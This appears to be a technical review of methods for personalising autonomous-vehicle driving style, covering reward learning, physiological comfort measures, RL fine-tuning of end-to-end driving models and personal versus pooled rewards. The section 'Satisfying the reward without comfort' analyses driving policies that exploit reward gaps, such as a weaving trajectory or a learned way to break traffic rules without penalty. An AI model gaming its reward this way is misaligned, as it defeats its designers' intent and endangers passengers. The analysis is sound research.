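| Bob's susceptibility | Average peak sickness per ride | Learned weight on sickness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.37 | 0.806 |
| Medium | 0.56 | 0.648 |
| High | 0.84 | 0.027 |

In the table, the weight on sickness probably falls when Bob gets sick easily because of the shape of the planner's cost function, not because he stops minding sickness. The function is nearly flat up to a sickness level of 0.75 and then rises steeply. Its value at 0.84 is 23 times its value at 0.37, although the higher level is only 2.3 times as bad for Bob. The program therefore needs a large weight to make sickness count at all on the flat part, but only a tiny one on the steep part. The overlap between acceleration and later sickness makes the weights even less clear.

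The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility, but each average comes from only four test rides. A version of the planner without the sickness cost and another without the acceleration cost each scored highest in four combinations, while the full version did so in only one.

The clearest failure involved "Zoey", who enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1 and then becomes extremely unhappy. At high susceptibility, her sickness reached 1.08 on one of four test rides, and her average score fell from 0.75 to −33.25. A weighted sum lets extra speed make up for extra sickness at any level of sickness, so it cannot represent her threshold, and a hard limit on sickness would suit her better.

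Ranking rides by their average score also has a weakness, because one second of fright in a one-minute ride counts for less than 2% of the average, even though it may be what a real passenger remembers.

### Measuring how real passengers feel

Experiments give little support to the assumption that a car can measure emotions. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced the motion of a real car. The car took a bend and braked for a stop sign, either calmly or more dynamically, and sometimes a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants continuously rated their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

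The pedestrian's presence made no significant difference to comfort when the car braked calmly, but doubled the drop in comfort when the car braked dynamically. Apart from the waiting time, the car's motion was the same with and without the pedestrian, so a reward based only on acceleration and jerk would give both rides the same score.

Facial expressions were a poor guide to discomfort. The researchers used emotion-classification software to analyse 24 people's faces in the most uncomfortable condition. Fifteen showed no reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy, perhaps from nervous amusement, and fear was never the dominant emotion. Rewarding a car when its passengers smile might therefore encourage uncomfortable driving, such as braking late for pedestrians.

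Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, did somewhat better. Van Elburg and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the knob position from five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the actual position in the middle of the scale, or within two points at the ends.

| Data used | Correct predictions | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Car's acceleration | 62.9% | 1.33 |
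| Skin conductance | 55.5% | 1.66 |
| Both | 65.1% | 1.35 |

Adding skin conductance to acceleration, which the car already measures, gained about two percentage points and did not reduce the average error. The comparison probably favored acceleration, because the same few rides appeared in the training and test data. However, acceleration cannot explain why two people rate the same ride differently, and a personal reward must account for that. Skin conductance can differ between them, but these results do not show that it helps much.

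*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) recorded 31 people's heart rate, gaze and facial expressions in a stationary simulator while they reported discomfort with a hand lever. The best model explained only 17% of the variation in comfort. Another model identified people's trust ratings on a ten-point scale with 94% accuracy, but its accuracy would probably be far lower for a new passenger. Each example covered ten seconds and started a tenth of a second after the previous one, so neighbouring examples shared 99% of their data. Cross-validation can then test the model on near-copies of its training examples.

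Bodily signals can even change in an unexpected direction. In *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems, 2018), a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h approached a lorry travelling at 80 km/h and began to brake only nine metres behind it. The 40 participants' pupils widened, they blinked less, and they pushed themselves back into their seats. But their heart rate fell during the moments they reported as uncomfortable, although the researchers had expected it to rise, and skin conductance measured by a wristband showed no effect. A program that treated a slower heart rate as a sign of comfort would therefore learn to drive too close to the vehicle ahead.

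Two studies used real vehicles. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), passengers wore sensors while riding in an autonomous car in city traffic. Their brain activity correlated only slightly with the car's data, but their highest breathing rates occurred at similar places on the route. The researchers concluded that they also needed voice recordings to interpret these peaks. *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* compared human and autonomous driving in the same vehicle with 38 volunteers. The volunteers' brain activity indicated less positive feelings during the autonomous rides but no difference in arousal. Such a signal may reflect whether a human or the car is driving as well as the driving style, and changing the reward's weight on jerk would not help with a reaction to who is driving.

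Some researchers predict the passenger's reaction from the car's view of the road, so the passenger doesn't have to wear sensors during the ride. *Visceral Machines* (2018) trained a neural network to predict drivers' pulse amplitude from video and combined this prediction with an ordinary reward for the driving task. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) predicted brain responses to sudden braking by the car ahead, using data from 20 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Its reward penalises scenes predicted to cause a strong response, and it improved collision avoidance in simulation. But a network whose only input is the road scene predicts the same reaction for everyone, so it cannot learn that one passenger is more nervous than another.

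It may also predict badly for people unlike those who supplied the data. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which describes a general method for learning from people's reactions, warns of this risk. Van Elburg and colleagues had to leave out some participants because the software could not read their faces reliably, for reasons including glasses and skin tone.

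### What silence means

Most of the time, drivers do not intervene. Expert Intervention Learning, a robot-training method that Schwager and colleagues draw on, treats these periods as evidence of good behaviour. This assumption was mostly reasonable for the commuters, since 13 of the 17 said they were satisfied with the function in the situations where they had not intervened, while three were neutral and one was dissatisfied.

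Other experiments show that people can be uncomfortable without doing anything about it. Van Elburg's participants had an emergency stop button, and none of them pressed it or mentioned wanting to, although their comfort ratings fell sharply. Stopping the car is a drastic response to mild discomfort, so their not pressing the button shows only that they found the ride tolerable. Beggiato's participants only had to squeeze a lever, but in 32 of the 240 approaches to the lorry they did not. They may have been comfortable at a distance of four metres or not paying attention.

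How much a program should infer from a lack of interventions depends on which of these explanations is likely. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be the calm rider, who wants a six-second lane change, or the brisk one, who wants four seconds. The car always takes four. The calm rider intervenes in 20% of lane changes and the brisk one in 2%. After one lane change without an intervention, the probability that the driver is calm falls only from 50% to 45%. After ten, it is 12%. But if there is an even chance that the driver was looking at her phone the whole time, ten lane changes without an intervention reduce it only to 38%. A car that monitors whether the driver is watching the road could account for her inattention.

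Tolerance also affects where learning stops. Suppose a driver wants to go 24 metres per second on a stretch of road and tolerates anything within one metre per second of that. If the car starts at 20 and she corrects it to exactly 24 each time, Schwager's averaging raises the plan to 22 and then to 23, and she stops intervening. If the car starts at 28, the plan falls to 26 and then to 25. The final speed depends on the starting speed, and in both cases it differs from the one she wants even though the intervention rate is zero.

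## Training end-to-end driving models towards a style

The methods so far change values an engineer can look up, such as a planner's weights or the speed stored for a bend. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or control commands. Developers train it to imitate recorded driving, and none of its millions of parameters stands for jerk or headway. They can give it a style by fine-tuning it after this training. The network proposes trajectories, a reward function scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring proposals more likely.

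Imitation alone reproduces the mixture of styles in the recordings. If nine in ten drivers stay behind a lorry and one overtakes, a network that imitates them well will output an overtaking manoeuvre about one time in ten. Fine-tuning can raise that share without teaching the network a new manoeuvre.

### Rewarding closeness to a style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners. It starts from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible output by removing the noise in small steps. The model takes camera images, laser scans and the car's recent movement, and after ten steps outputs eight positions covering the next four seconds. Different noise leads to different trajectories, so the model can generate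 both following and overtaking for the same scene.

Fine-tuning then repeats four steps:

1. Take a scene in which a person drove in the wanted style, and let the model propose eight trajectories.
2. Reward each proposal for closeness to the person's trajectory. Half of the reward depends on the average error over all eight positions and half on the error at the last one.
3. Compare each reward $r_k$ with the others in the group: $A_k = (r_k - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
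4. Make the proposals with a positive $A_k$ more probable and those with a negative $A_k$ less probable.

The comparison within the group comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Without GRPO, developers would often train a second network to predict how much reward a scene normally yields, so that the driving network isn't rewarded merely for being given an easy scene. Since all eight proposals are for the same scene, their average reward can serve as that prediction.

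Suppose the person behind the lorry made the four-second lane change, and the model makes only four proposals. The table uses the usual distance penalty, which grows with the square of the error up to one metre and linearly beyond that.

| Proposal | Reward | $A$, all four proposals | $A$, lane changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently and stay behind | −4.62 | −1.73 | |
| Change lanes in 6 seconds | −0.35 | +0.47 | −1.40 |
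| Change lanes in 5 seconds | −0.08 | +0.61 | +0.50 |
| Change lanes in 4.5 seconds | −0.02 | +0.64 | +0.90 |

At first, training encourages all three lane changes almost equally. Once the model stops proposing to stay behind, training discourages the six-second change because it is now the worst in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences, so training keeps pushing towards the person's exact positions even when every proposal is already close to them.

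There is much less style data than original training data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-made reward captures only part of good driving. They therefore add an imitation term, which trains the model to keep giving high probability to trajectories from an earlier frozen copy of the model. Varying this term's weight from 0.1 down to zero changed the average error on aggressive test scenes only from 1.18 to 1.13. They report this comparison only for aggressive scenes, so it does not test whether the term protects driving ability in other scenes.

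### What the aggressiveness results show

Li and colleagues first tried to label driving styles by hand but found it too slow. They instead used takeovers, sorted into six classes such as "too conservative", to identify the kinds of situation in which style is apparent. They then used rules to find the moments when the driver began to change speed or direction, and inspectors checked a random sample. The resulting 4,489 clips all represent one style, "aggressive" driving.

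The next table compares the original model with two tuned versions. One continued imitation training on the aggressive clips, and the other used the reward. "Average" is the mean distance of all proposals from the human trajectory, and "closest" is the distance of the nearest proposal.

| Model | Aggressive scenes, average | Aggressive scenes, closest | Ordinary scenes, average | Ordinary scenes, closest |
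|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.49 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.37 |
| Tuned by imitation | 1.25 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Tuned by reward | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

Training with the reward gave the lowest average error in both kinds of scene, but the model's closest proposal was farther from the aggressive driver than the original model's had been. The proposals also became less varied. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model making fewer outlying proposals, which lowers the average error even if the model does not become more aggressive.

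The human evaluation therefore carries more weight. Five professional annotators compared trajectories from the original and tuned models in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the requested style. They judged the reward-tuned model better or equal in 75% of cases and the imitation-tuned model in 65%. Ties count in the tuned model's favour, so a model identical to the original could score 100%. Li and colleagues also chose scenes in which the original model clearly missed the style, which made improvement easier. The comparison between the two tuned models is more informative, and it favours the reward-tuned model.

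### The NavSim score

TrajHF is best known for scoring 93.95 on NavSim, a benchmark that uses recorded sensor data and checks four-second plans in a simulation where other road users do not react. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, give the formula for the score of a single plan:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC its time to collision and C its comfort. An at-fault collision can reduce the whole score to zero, while a comfort mark of zero lowers it by at most 17 points out of 100, as much as losing 40% of the progress mark.

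Comfort scores barely differ between models. TrajHF scores 99.8, human drivers score 99.9, and most of TrajHF's competitors score 100. Even a simple network that receives only the car's own motion and no images scores 100 for comfort, although its total score is 65.6. Models with similar totals can also differ in other ways. *RefineDrive* (2026) describes two versions of a model with similar total NavSim scores, one of which had better safety scores but made less progress.

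The 93.95 score also does not measure style. Li and colleagues obtained it with the underlying trajectory model, which they trained for this test without Li Auto's data. The model picked its answer from 100 proposals. They cite the score as evidence that TrajHF preserves important planning constraints, but they do not report a NavSim score for the model they tuned to drive aggressively.

### In what sense this is human feedback

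Li and colleagues define human feedback as a set of trajectories that people have ranked, but the reward they use measures the distance to one recorded trajectory and contains no rankings. People influence it only through the choice of recordings. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses a related reward, based on the distance to an expert's positions and speeds, and describes it as a form of imitation that also teaches the car to recover from its own deviations.

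The recordings contain a human judgment, since a driver who takes over from a timid car is objecting to its style. But the objection comes from the driver's seat, and it has the same limits as other interventions. The annotators gave feedback only during testing and only on aggressiveness, and nobody was asked about comfort at any stage.

### The objection that style is not safety

Shang and colleagues criticise TrajHF for aligning the model with a driving style without explicitly considering safety. They also explain why distance to a human trajectory is a poor measure of safety. An overtaking car that deviates only slightly from the human's trajectory can still leave the lane or hit something. The usual distance measures also penalise errors in opposite directions equally. If a lorry ahead brakes and the human driver stops two metres behind it, a plan that ends three metres beyond the human's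 position hits the lorry, but receives the same penalty as a harmless plan that ends three metres short.

Their own method starts with a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories and trains the network to favour those that are close to the human's and score well under NavSim's rules. It then pairs a preferred trajectory, which has the best combined score, with a rejected one that is close to the human's but has a NavSim score below 0.3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred trajectory more probable relative to the rejected one. The network scored 82.5 on NavSim with imitation alone, 88.8 with the combined target, and 90.0 after DPO.

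TrajHF partly addresses the criticism by filtering out unsuitable proposals and using an imitation term to keep the model near its original behaviour. But the paper does not compare collisions before and after style tuning, so the criticism still stands on the published evidence. One of its showcase scenes has cyclists or pedestrians and a parked vehicle ahead, with a car in the oncoming lane. The original model follows slowly, while the tuned one plans to pass using the opposite lane. Li and colleagues present this as more aggressive and efficient, but a picture of the plan cannot show that it is safe.

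Safety tuning does not necessarily make driving more comfortable. On Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which the model controls the car, the method of Shang and colleagues had a driving score of 62.0, compared with 45.8 for UniAD and 42.4 for VAD, two established models. Its comfort score was lower than theirs, at 26.8 compared with 43.6 for UniAD and 46.0 for VAD.

### Rewards that depend on an instruction

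TrajHF needs a new set of recordings for every style. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, instead derive the reward from what a passenger might say. Their network is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and outputs driving commands. The reward for following an instruction has three terms:

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}.$$

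The safety term is 1 if time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term falls exponentially as the car's speed moves away from a preferred speed. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay below limits and 0 otherwise. A large language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed within preset bounds. Experts then revise its proposals. All this happens during training, so the finished network can respond to an instruction directly.

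To use invented numbers, the passenger who is reading might have weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, a preferred speed of 25 m/s, a time-to-collision threshold of ten seconds and a comfort limit equivalent to 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Staying behind the lorry then earns the full reward once the car has settled. The four-second lane change fails the comfort test, and the six-second one fails the safety test because its time to collision drops to nine seconds. The passenger who is late for a train might have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a preferred speed of 30 m/s, a time-to-collision threshold of four seconds and a comfort limit of 1.5 m/s². With these settings, both lane changes pass every test and earn the same reward, although the six-second one is smoother.

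Wang and colleagues also want the car to reflect a driver's long-term habits. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire and drove twenty scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turns each person's questionnaire into a vector, another does the same for their driving, and training makes the two vectors more similar if they come from the same person and less similar if they don't. A separate round of GRPO then rewards actions similar to the driver's. In both kinds of training, the network learns corrections to speed and steering, which it adds to the commands of an existing model, SimLingo.

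The table gives Bench2Drive results for the untuned SimLingo, Drive My Way with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the full version of Drive My Way. Higher values are better.

| Model | Comfort, aggressive | Comfort, neutral | Comfort, conservative | Driving score, aggressive | Driving score, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 18.6 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| Fixed weights | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
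| Instruction-dependent weights | 21.6 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 79.5 | 82.7 |

Instruction-dependent weights clearly produce more distinct styles. But the fixed-weight version did worse on comfort than the untuned model in every style, even though almost a third of its reward was for comfort. One possible cause is that the comfort term evaluates each command separately, so a car can stay within the limits at every moment and still change its commands abruptly.

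The reported accelerations also seem too high for a comfortable ride. Under conservative instructions, the full version averaged 5.26 m/s², compared with 5.29 m/s² for SimLingo. De Winkel's participants called a forward acceleration that peaked at only 2.12 m/s² "very bad". The figures may reflect the simulator or how the researchers averaged them, but they show that the "conservative" driving was gentler than the "aggressive" driving without necessarily being gentle.

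Ten evaluators rated how similar the car's driving was to a driver's own recordings. Their average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10 for the four drivers whom Wang and colleagues discuss in detail, two of whom were not included in this part of the training. Five other evaluators watched video clips and rated how well the car followed its instructions, along with its comfort, efficiency and apparent safety. They rated Drive My Way higher than SimLingo, but the published ratings combine all these qualities in one number. Viewers also cannot feel acceleration in a clip, and Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the system in a real vehicle.

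*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) makes driving style adjustable by randomly varying the reward weights during training and giving the network those weights as input. Developers can then select a "careful-driver" setting after training. *PersonaDrive* (2026) instead retrieves examples from a separate database for each style. Under Drive My Way's evaluation protocol, it reports driving scores 6.7% to 11.6% higher, depending on the style.

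### A slider for aggressiveness

Because an instruction such as "drive a bit faster" is vague, *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a slider from −1 (conservative) to +1 (aggressive). The network learns this scale from pairs of recorded moments, each pair labelled with the more aggressive moment, using the same exponential choice model as for preference queries. It also learns to imitate the recorded action given the scene and the style value, so it can produce driving that matches the value the user sets. Unlike the other two systems, STAGE does not search for the trajectory with the highest reward, because the style value only selects which kind of driving the network imitates.

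To save labour, Liu and colleagues wrote a rule to label the pairs instead of having people do it. The rule gives points for speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, it adds points for closeness to that vehicle and for deviation from the lane line. The learned scale can therefore only reflect the researchers' definition of aggressiveness. On the motorway, the lorry is never closer than 45 metres before the car leaves the lane. If no other vehicle is nearby, the four-second and six-second lane changes get the same score because their speed and throttle are the same, so the slider is not trained to separate them.

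The labels also give only the order of driving styles, not how far apart they are, so moving the slider from 0 to 0.5 may not feel like half the change from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same value can seem aggressive in one scene and timid in another, so a driver might have to keep adjusting it.

The data for STAGE are recordings of people who deliberately drove in different styles in the MetaDrive simulator. Across 20 random test scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 83.4% for the best alternative. The results varied so much between scenarios that this difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if the runs were independent. STAGE also reproduced the style of a human drive better than a system with three fixed styles, but that test measured style with STAGE's own style module. The evidence for comfort is that the car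 braked less often and used less throttle than some alternatives. The paper reports no ratings by passengers or observers.

### Where people enter the three systems

| | TrajHF | Drive My Way | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data in training | Takeovers and recordings of aggressive driving | Driving and questionnaires from 30 people | Recordings of deliberately varied driving |
| Written or revised by hand | Distance reward, rules for finding key moments | Reward terms and bounds, review of the weights | Aggressiveness rule that labels the pairs |
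| Protection of safety | Imitation term, filtering of proposals | Time-to-collision term, commands of the base model | Imitation of recorded driving |
| Human evaluation | Five annotators judged style | Ten people rated similarity, five rated clips | None reported |
| Rides in a real car or moving simulator | None | None | None |

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classifies Drive My Way as preference-based alignment and notes that such methods depend on how well their comparisons reflect real human preferences. None of the three systems learns from passengers' comparisons. Drive My Way comes closest to accounting for what a passenger wants, but it relies on a language model and experts to convert the passenger's words into numbers.

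### Satisfying the reward without comfort

A network that maximises a reward can exploit whatever the reward leaves out. Suppose the car follows the human's four-second lane change but weaves around it, five centimetres to the left at one half-second mark and five to the right at the next. TrajHF's reward for this is about −0.001, better than the −0.02 for a smooth lane change that takes 4.5 seconds. Driving this weave would add as much as 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration and 12 m/s³ of jerk to a lane change whose own jerk peaks at 3.3 m/s³. The reward does little to discourage such a weave, although training on human driving makes it unlikely and the car's steering controller might smooth it out.

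The problem can arise even when people have rated the trajectories directly. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark score that is based on such ratings but checks the car's position only after three and five seconds. The paper warns that the positions in between can drift without affecting the score, so it checks every second during training. This prevents large detours but would miss the weave, which repeats once a second and so would leave the car the same five centimetres off at every check.

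Rules written by hand have similar gaps. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, an early reward penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when this distance was large, and learned to break the rules without being penalised when it was small. The researchers solved this by placing an invisible vehicle at the stop line, which the car approached like any other vehicle. Combining many aims in one number creates more gaps, so *HAD* (2026) compares trajectories on each safety measure separately before combining the results.

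*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a test that keeps safety and style apart. It first discards trajectories whose style changes the safety verdict. It then scores the rest for harshness and for how closely they pass others, each relative to a human driver:

$$z = \frac{\text{value for the car} - \text{value for the human}}{\text{standard deviation across the systems tested}}.$$

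The weaving car would receive a high harshness score even though its positions match the human driver's. But a score of zero means the car is as harsh as the human driver, and many passengers in the earlier studies wanted a calmer ride than that.

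## One reward for each person or one for everyone

A score that compares a car with a human driver depends on which human the researchers choose. Many learned rewards come from the combined recordings of many people, and a car that uses such a reward may not drive like any of them.

Suppose one driver always changes lanes in four seconds and another always takes six. A learner pools their recordings, fixes the weight on time at 1, and looks for the single weight on squared jerk that reproduces their average. The integrated squared jerk is 8.61 for the quick change and 1.13 for the slow one, so the fitted duration $T$ has to satisfy

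$$\frac{720\,D^2}{T^5} = \frac{8.61 + 1.13}{2} = 4.87, \qquad \text{which gives } T \approx 4.5 \text{ seconds.}$$

Neither driver changes lanes in 4.5 seconds. That time is closer to the brisk driver's because squared jerk rises steeply as a lane change gets shorter, and her driving accounts for 88% of the total squared jerk.

This compromise suits the brisk driver much better than the calm one. The weight on time is 1, so each driver's cost is in seconds, and it equals the extra travel time they would accept to get their own lane change back. The brisk driver would accept 0.14 seconds and the calm driver 2.4 seconds.

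Averaging the two drivers' weights on jerk instead would favour the calm driver. Her weight is 1.06 and the brisk driver's is 0.09, and a car that used the average would take 5.4 seconds.

The driver in the earlier example who alternated between four and six seconds would produce the same recordings. A learner therefore cannot distinguish two consistent drivers from one inconsistent driver unless each recording is labeled with its driver.

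### Between one reward and one per person

Developers do not have to choose between a single reward for everyone and a separate one for each person.

| Approach | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | Recordings or answers from many people, who can stay anonymous | The average may suit nobody |
| A few named profiles | Hand tuning or labelled examples, and a choice by the user | The user has to guess what a name means |
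| Clusters or a mixture of rewards | Data from many people, and a little from the user | People between two groups get a poor fit |
| A shared starting point, adapted to each person | Data from many identified people, and some from the user | Unusual people get something close to the average at first |
| A fully personal reward | Repeated data from one person in many situations | It mistakes chance for taste, and has no guidance for new situations |

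Drivers can already buy cars with named profiles, such as the Chill, Average and Assertive profiles that Tesla has offered in its driver-assistance software. Picking a profile requires no learning by the car. But "Assertive" could mean a quicker lane change, a smaller gap or a higher speed, and someone who wants quick lane changes and a large gap may not find a profile that offers both.

Clustering finds the groups in the data instead. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017) argue that one reward may not explain human behaviour because people can be inconsistent. Their method alternates between sorting demonstrations into groups and learning a reward for each group.

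The lane changes illustrate a common version of this procedure. Suppose the learner has provisional rewards for a calm group and a brisk group of equal size, and each driver chooses a change lasting four, five or six seconds. With costs multiplied by 0.2 to allow for inconsistency, a calm driver chooses five seconds 39% of the time and a brisk driver 26%. A recorded five-second change therefore belongs to the calm group with probability $0.39/(0.39+0.26) = 0.60$. For a four-second change the probability is 0.18, and for a six-second change it is 0.92. The learner counts each recording towards both groups in these proportions, fits the two rewards again, and repeats until the values converge.

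The result can depend on the starting point. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) start by clustering demonstrations by their features, and they prove that this alone gives nearly optimal rewards if the groups are distinct enough. Driving styles may not be that distinct, and a passenger who wants five seconds would then get a reward meant for people who want four or six. This matters less for *HAD-Gen* (2025), which also learns one reward per cluster but uses the rewards to simulate traffic, which needs a realistic mix of driving styles rather than the right style for a particular passenger.

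Comparisons between two options can hide the groups. If half of the passengers prefer shorter lane changes and half prefer longer ones, every pair of durations splits them evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference and everyone answered at random. Asking each passenger to rank lane changes of four, five and six seconds would separate the two cases, because about a third of the indifferent passengers would rank five seconds first and none of the others would. Bıyık's (2022) dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, includes a method for learning several rewards from rankings.

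How finely to divide people depends on how noisy the data are. Sun and colleagues compared one pooled reward, three clustered rewards, and a reward averaged over the recorded trajectories most similar to the new driver's. On artificial data from two known groups, the reward from the single most similar trajectory predicted best. On 60 real drives through roundabouts, the average error was 9.91 metres for the pooled reward, 8.67 for the clusters and 6.46 for an average over 19 similar trajectories. Predictions were worse with fewer than 19, which Sun and colleagues attribute to measurement noise and sparse data. For a driver with only one recording, a reward averaged over similar drivers can work better than one learned from that recording alone.

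### Starting from what most people want

A shared starting point applies the same idea to an identified person. Suppose $\bar T$ is the average duration of a person's $n$ recorded lane changes and $T_0$ is the average over all drivers. A simple hierarchical model, which treats each driver as a draw from a population, estimates the person's usual duration as

$$\hat T = r\,\bar T + (1-r)\,T_0, \qquad r = \frac{n\,\sigma_b^2}{n\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

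Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between drivers' usual durations, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of one driver's lane changes around their own usual duration. If the population average is five seconds and three-quarters of the total variance lies between drivers, one recorded four-second lane change moves the estimate of that driver's usual duration to 4.25 seconds. If only a quarter lies between drivers, one recording moves the estimate to 4.75 seconds, and it takes nine such recordings to reach 4.25.

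The model pulls everyone's estimate toward the average, including those of people who really are unusual. For someone who always takes eight seconds, it would estimate 7.25 seconds after one recording in the first case and 5.75 in the second.

Car-following researchers apply the same principle to how drivers respond to the vehicle ahead. *MetaFollower* (2024) cites a model whose random coefficients let the strength of those responses differ between drivers. *Driver Identification through Stochastic Multi-State Car-Following Modeling* (2020) describes a hierarchical model whose parameters can also change gradually over time.

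### Differences between drivers and within one driver

How quickly a car can learn a driver's style therefore depends on how much drivers differ from each other compared with how much each driver varies between occasions. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using repeated measurements. Eleven drivers each followed an autonomous car through the same speed programme up to 12 times. Differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the residual variance, and variation within drivers for 24.7%.

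This supports personal rewards, but the conditions were unusually constant. All 109 recorded runs used the same site, pair of vehicles and speed programme. Differences in traffic, weather and hurry over months of ordinary trips would probably raise the share of variation that occurs within each driver.

By contrast, *Offline reconstruction of missing vehicle trajectory data from 3D LIDAR* (2017) cites a study in which variation within drivers caused more of the error in fitted car-following models than differences between drivers did. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites a similar finding about fluctuations in car-following. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Two drivers can keep very different average gaps while each fluctuates a lot around their own average.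 A study of average gaps would then mainly show the difference between the drivers, and a study of the fluctuations would mainly show the variation within each.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a driver's deviations from a fitted model persist. They subtracted the acceleration the model predicted from the acceleration they recorded, and the difference had a correlation of 0.57 with its value five seconds later, compared with 0.22 for a model that adds fresh random noise at every moment. Errors in the fitted model may explain some of this persistence. Whatever the cause, two pieces of the same drive resemble each other more than two drives by the same person might, so a test on pieces of one drive can make a driver look more consistent than they are.

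Acceleration is also hard to compare across roads, even for the same person, because a car can accelerate less at high speed. Makridis, Anesiadou and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation*, lent one car to 20 drivers for about two weeks each. The car could accelerate at more than 4 m/s² at 10 m/s, but only at about 1 m/s² at 30 m/s. A driver who always used a quarter of the available acceleration would reach about 1 m/s² in town and 0.25 m/s² on the motorway. A reward based on raw acceleration would make her preferences appear to differ between the two roads, even though she drove the same way on both.

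Makridis and colleagues therefore divide each acceleration by what the car can deliver at that speed, then rescale the result to the range that all 20 drivers used at that speed. They describe each driver by the distribution of these scores, because a single average would hide how much the person varies. The number of usable accelerations ranged from 151 for one driver to 2,807 for another. A system that adapts to its users would face the same imbalance, and could rely more heavily on the population average for drivers with less data.

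### How much personal rewards improve predictions

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv compared personal and general rewards. They learned a separate reward for each of 100 vehicles recorded in morning traffic on US Highway 101, and a general reward from 150 short trajectories by 20 vehicles. They measured prediction error as the distance from the vehicle's actual position after five seconds to the nearest of the three most probable predictions.

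| Model | Average error (m) |
|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 |
| General reward | 2.68 |
| Standard models of following and lane changing | 4.50 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 |

The general reward achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over the standard models, and personalising added the rest. The difference between the two rewards is statistically significant, but the way they were tested favoured the personal ones. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, which Huang, Wu and Lv cut into 50 five-second pieces. Without overlap, these pieces would need 250 seconds of data, so they must overlap. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring pieces share roughly three-quarters of their data or more.

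The researchers then drew 35 pieces at random for training and kept 15 for testing. About nine in ten test pieces would have had a direct neighbour in the training set. The personal reward was therefore trained on much of the driving it had to predict, whereas the general reward came from only 20 vehicles. It would be fairer to train the personal reward on one day and test it on another, but these recordings do not allow that.

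The advantage of personal rewards also shrank under more realistic conditions. In the main test, surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths unless the modelled car forced them to react. When a model had to predict their movements instead, the error rose to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and 2.72 metres for the general one, and the difference fell from 0.62 to 0.41 metres. The researchers attribute this to the personal rewards' greater dependence on accurate forecasts.

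*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) had more data per driver but still had to group people. It used recordings of everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers divided speed and following distance into five ranges each and learned a reward for each of 42 drivers, based on how strongly the driver favoured each of the 25 combinations. They then sorted these rewards into four clusters. They tested the method on seven other drivers, each with more than 60 recorded stretches of car-following. The program compared up to ten of a driver's stretches with each cluster and assigned the driver the average reward of the most similar cluster.

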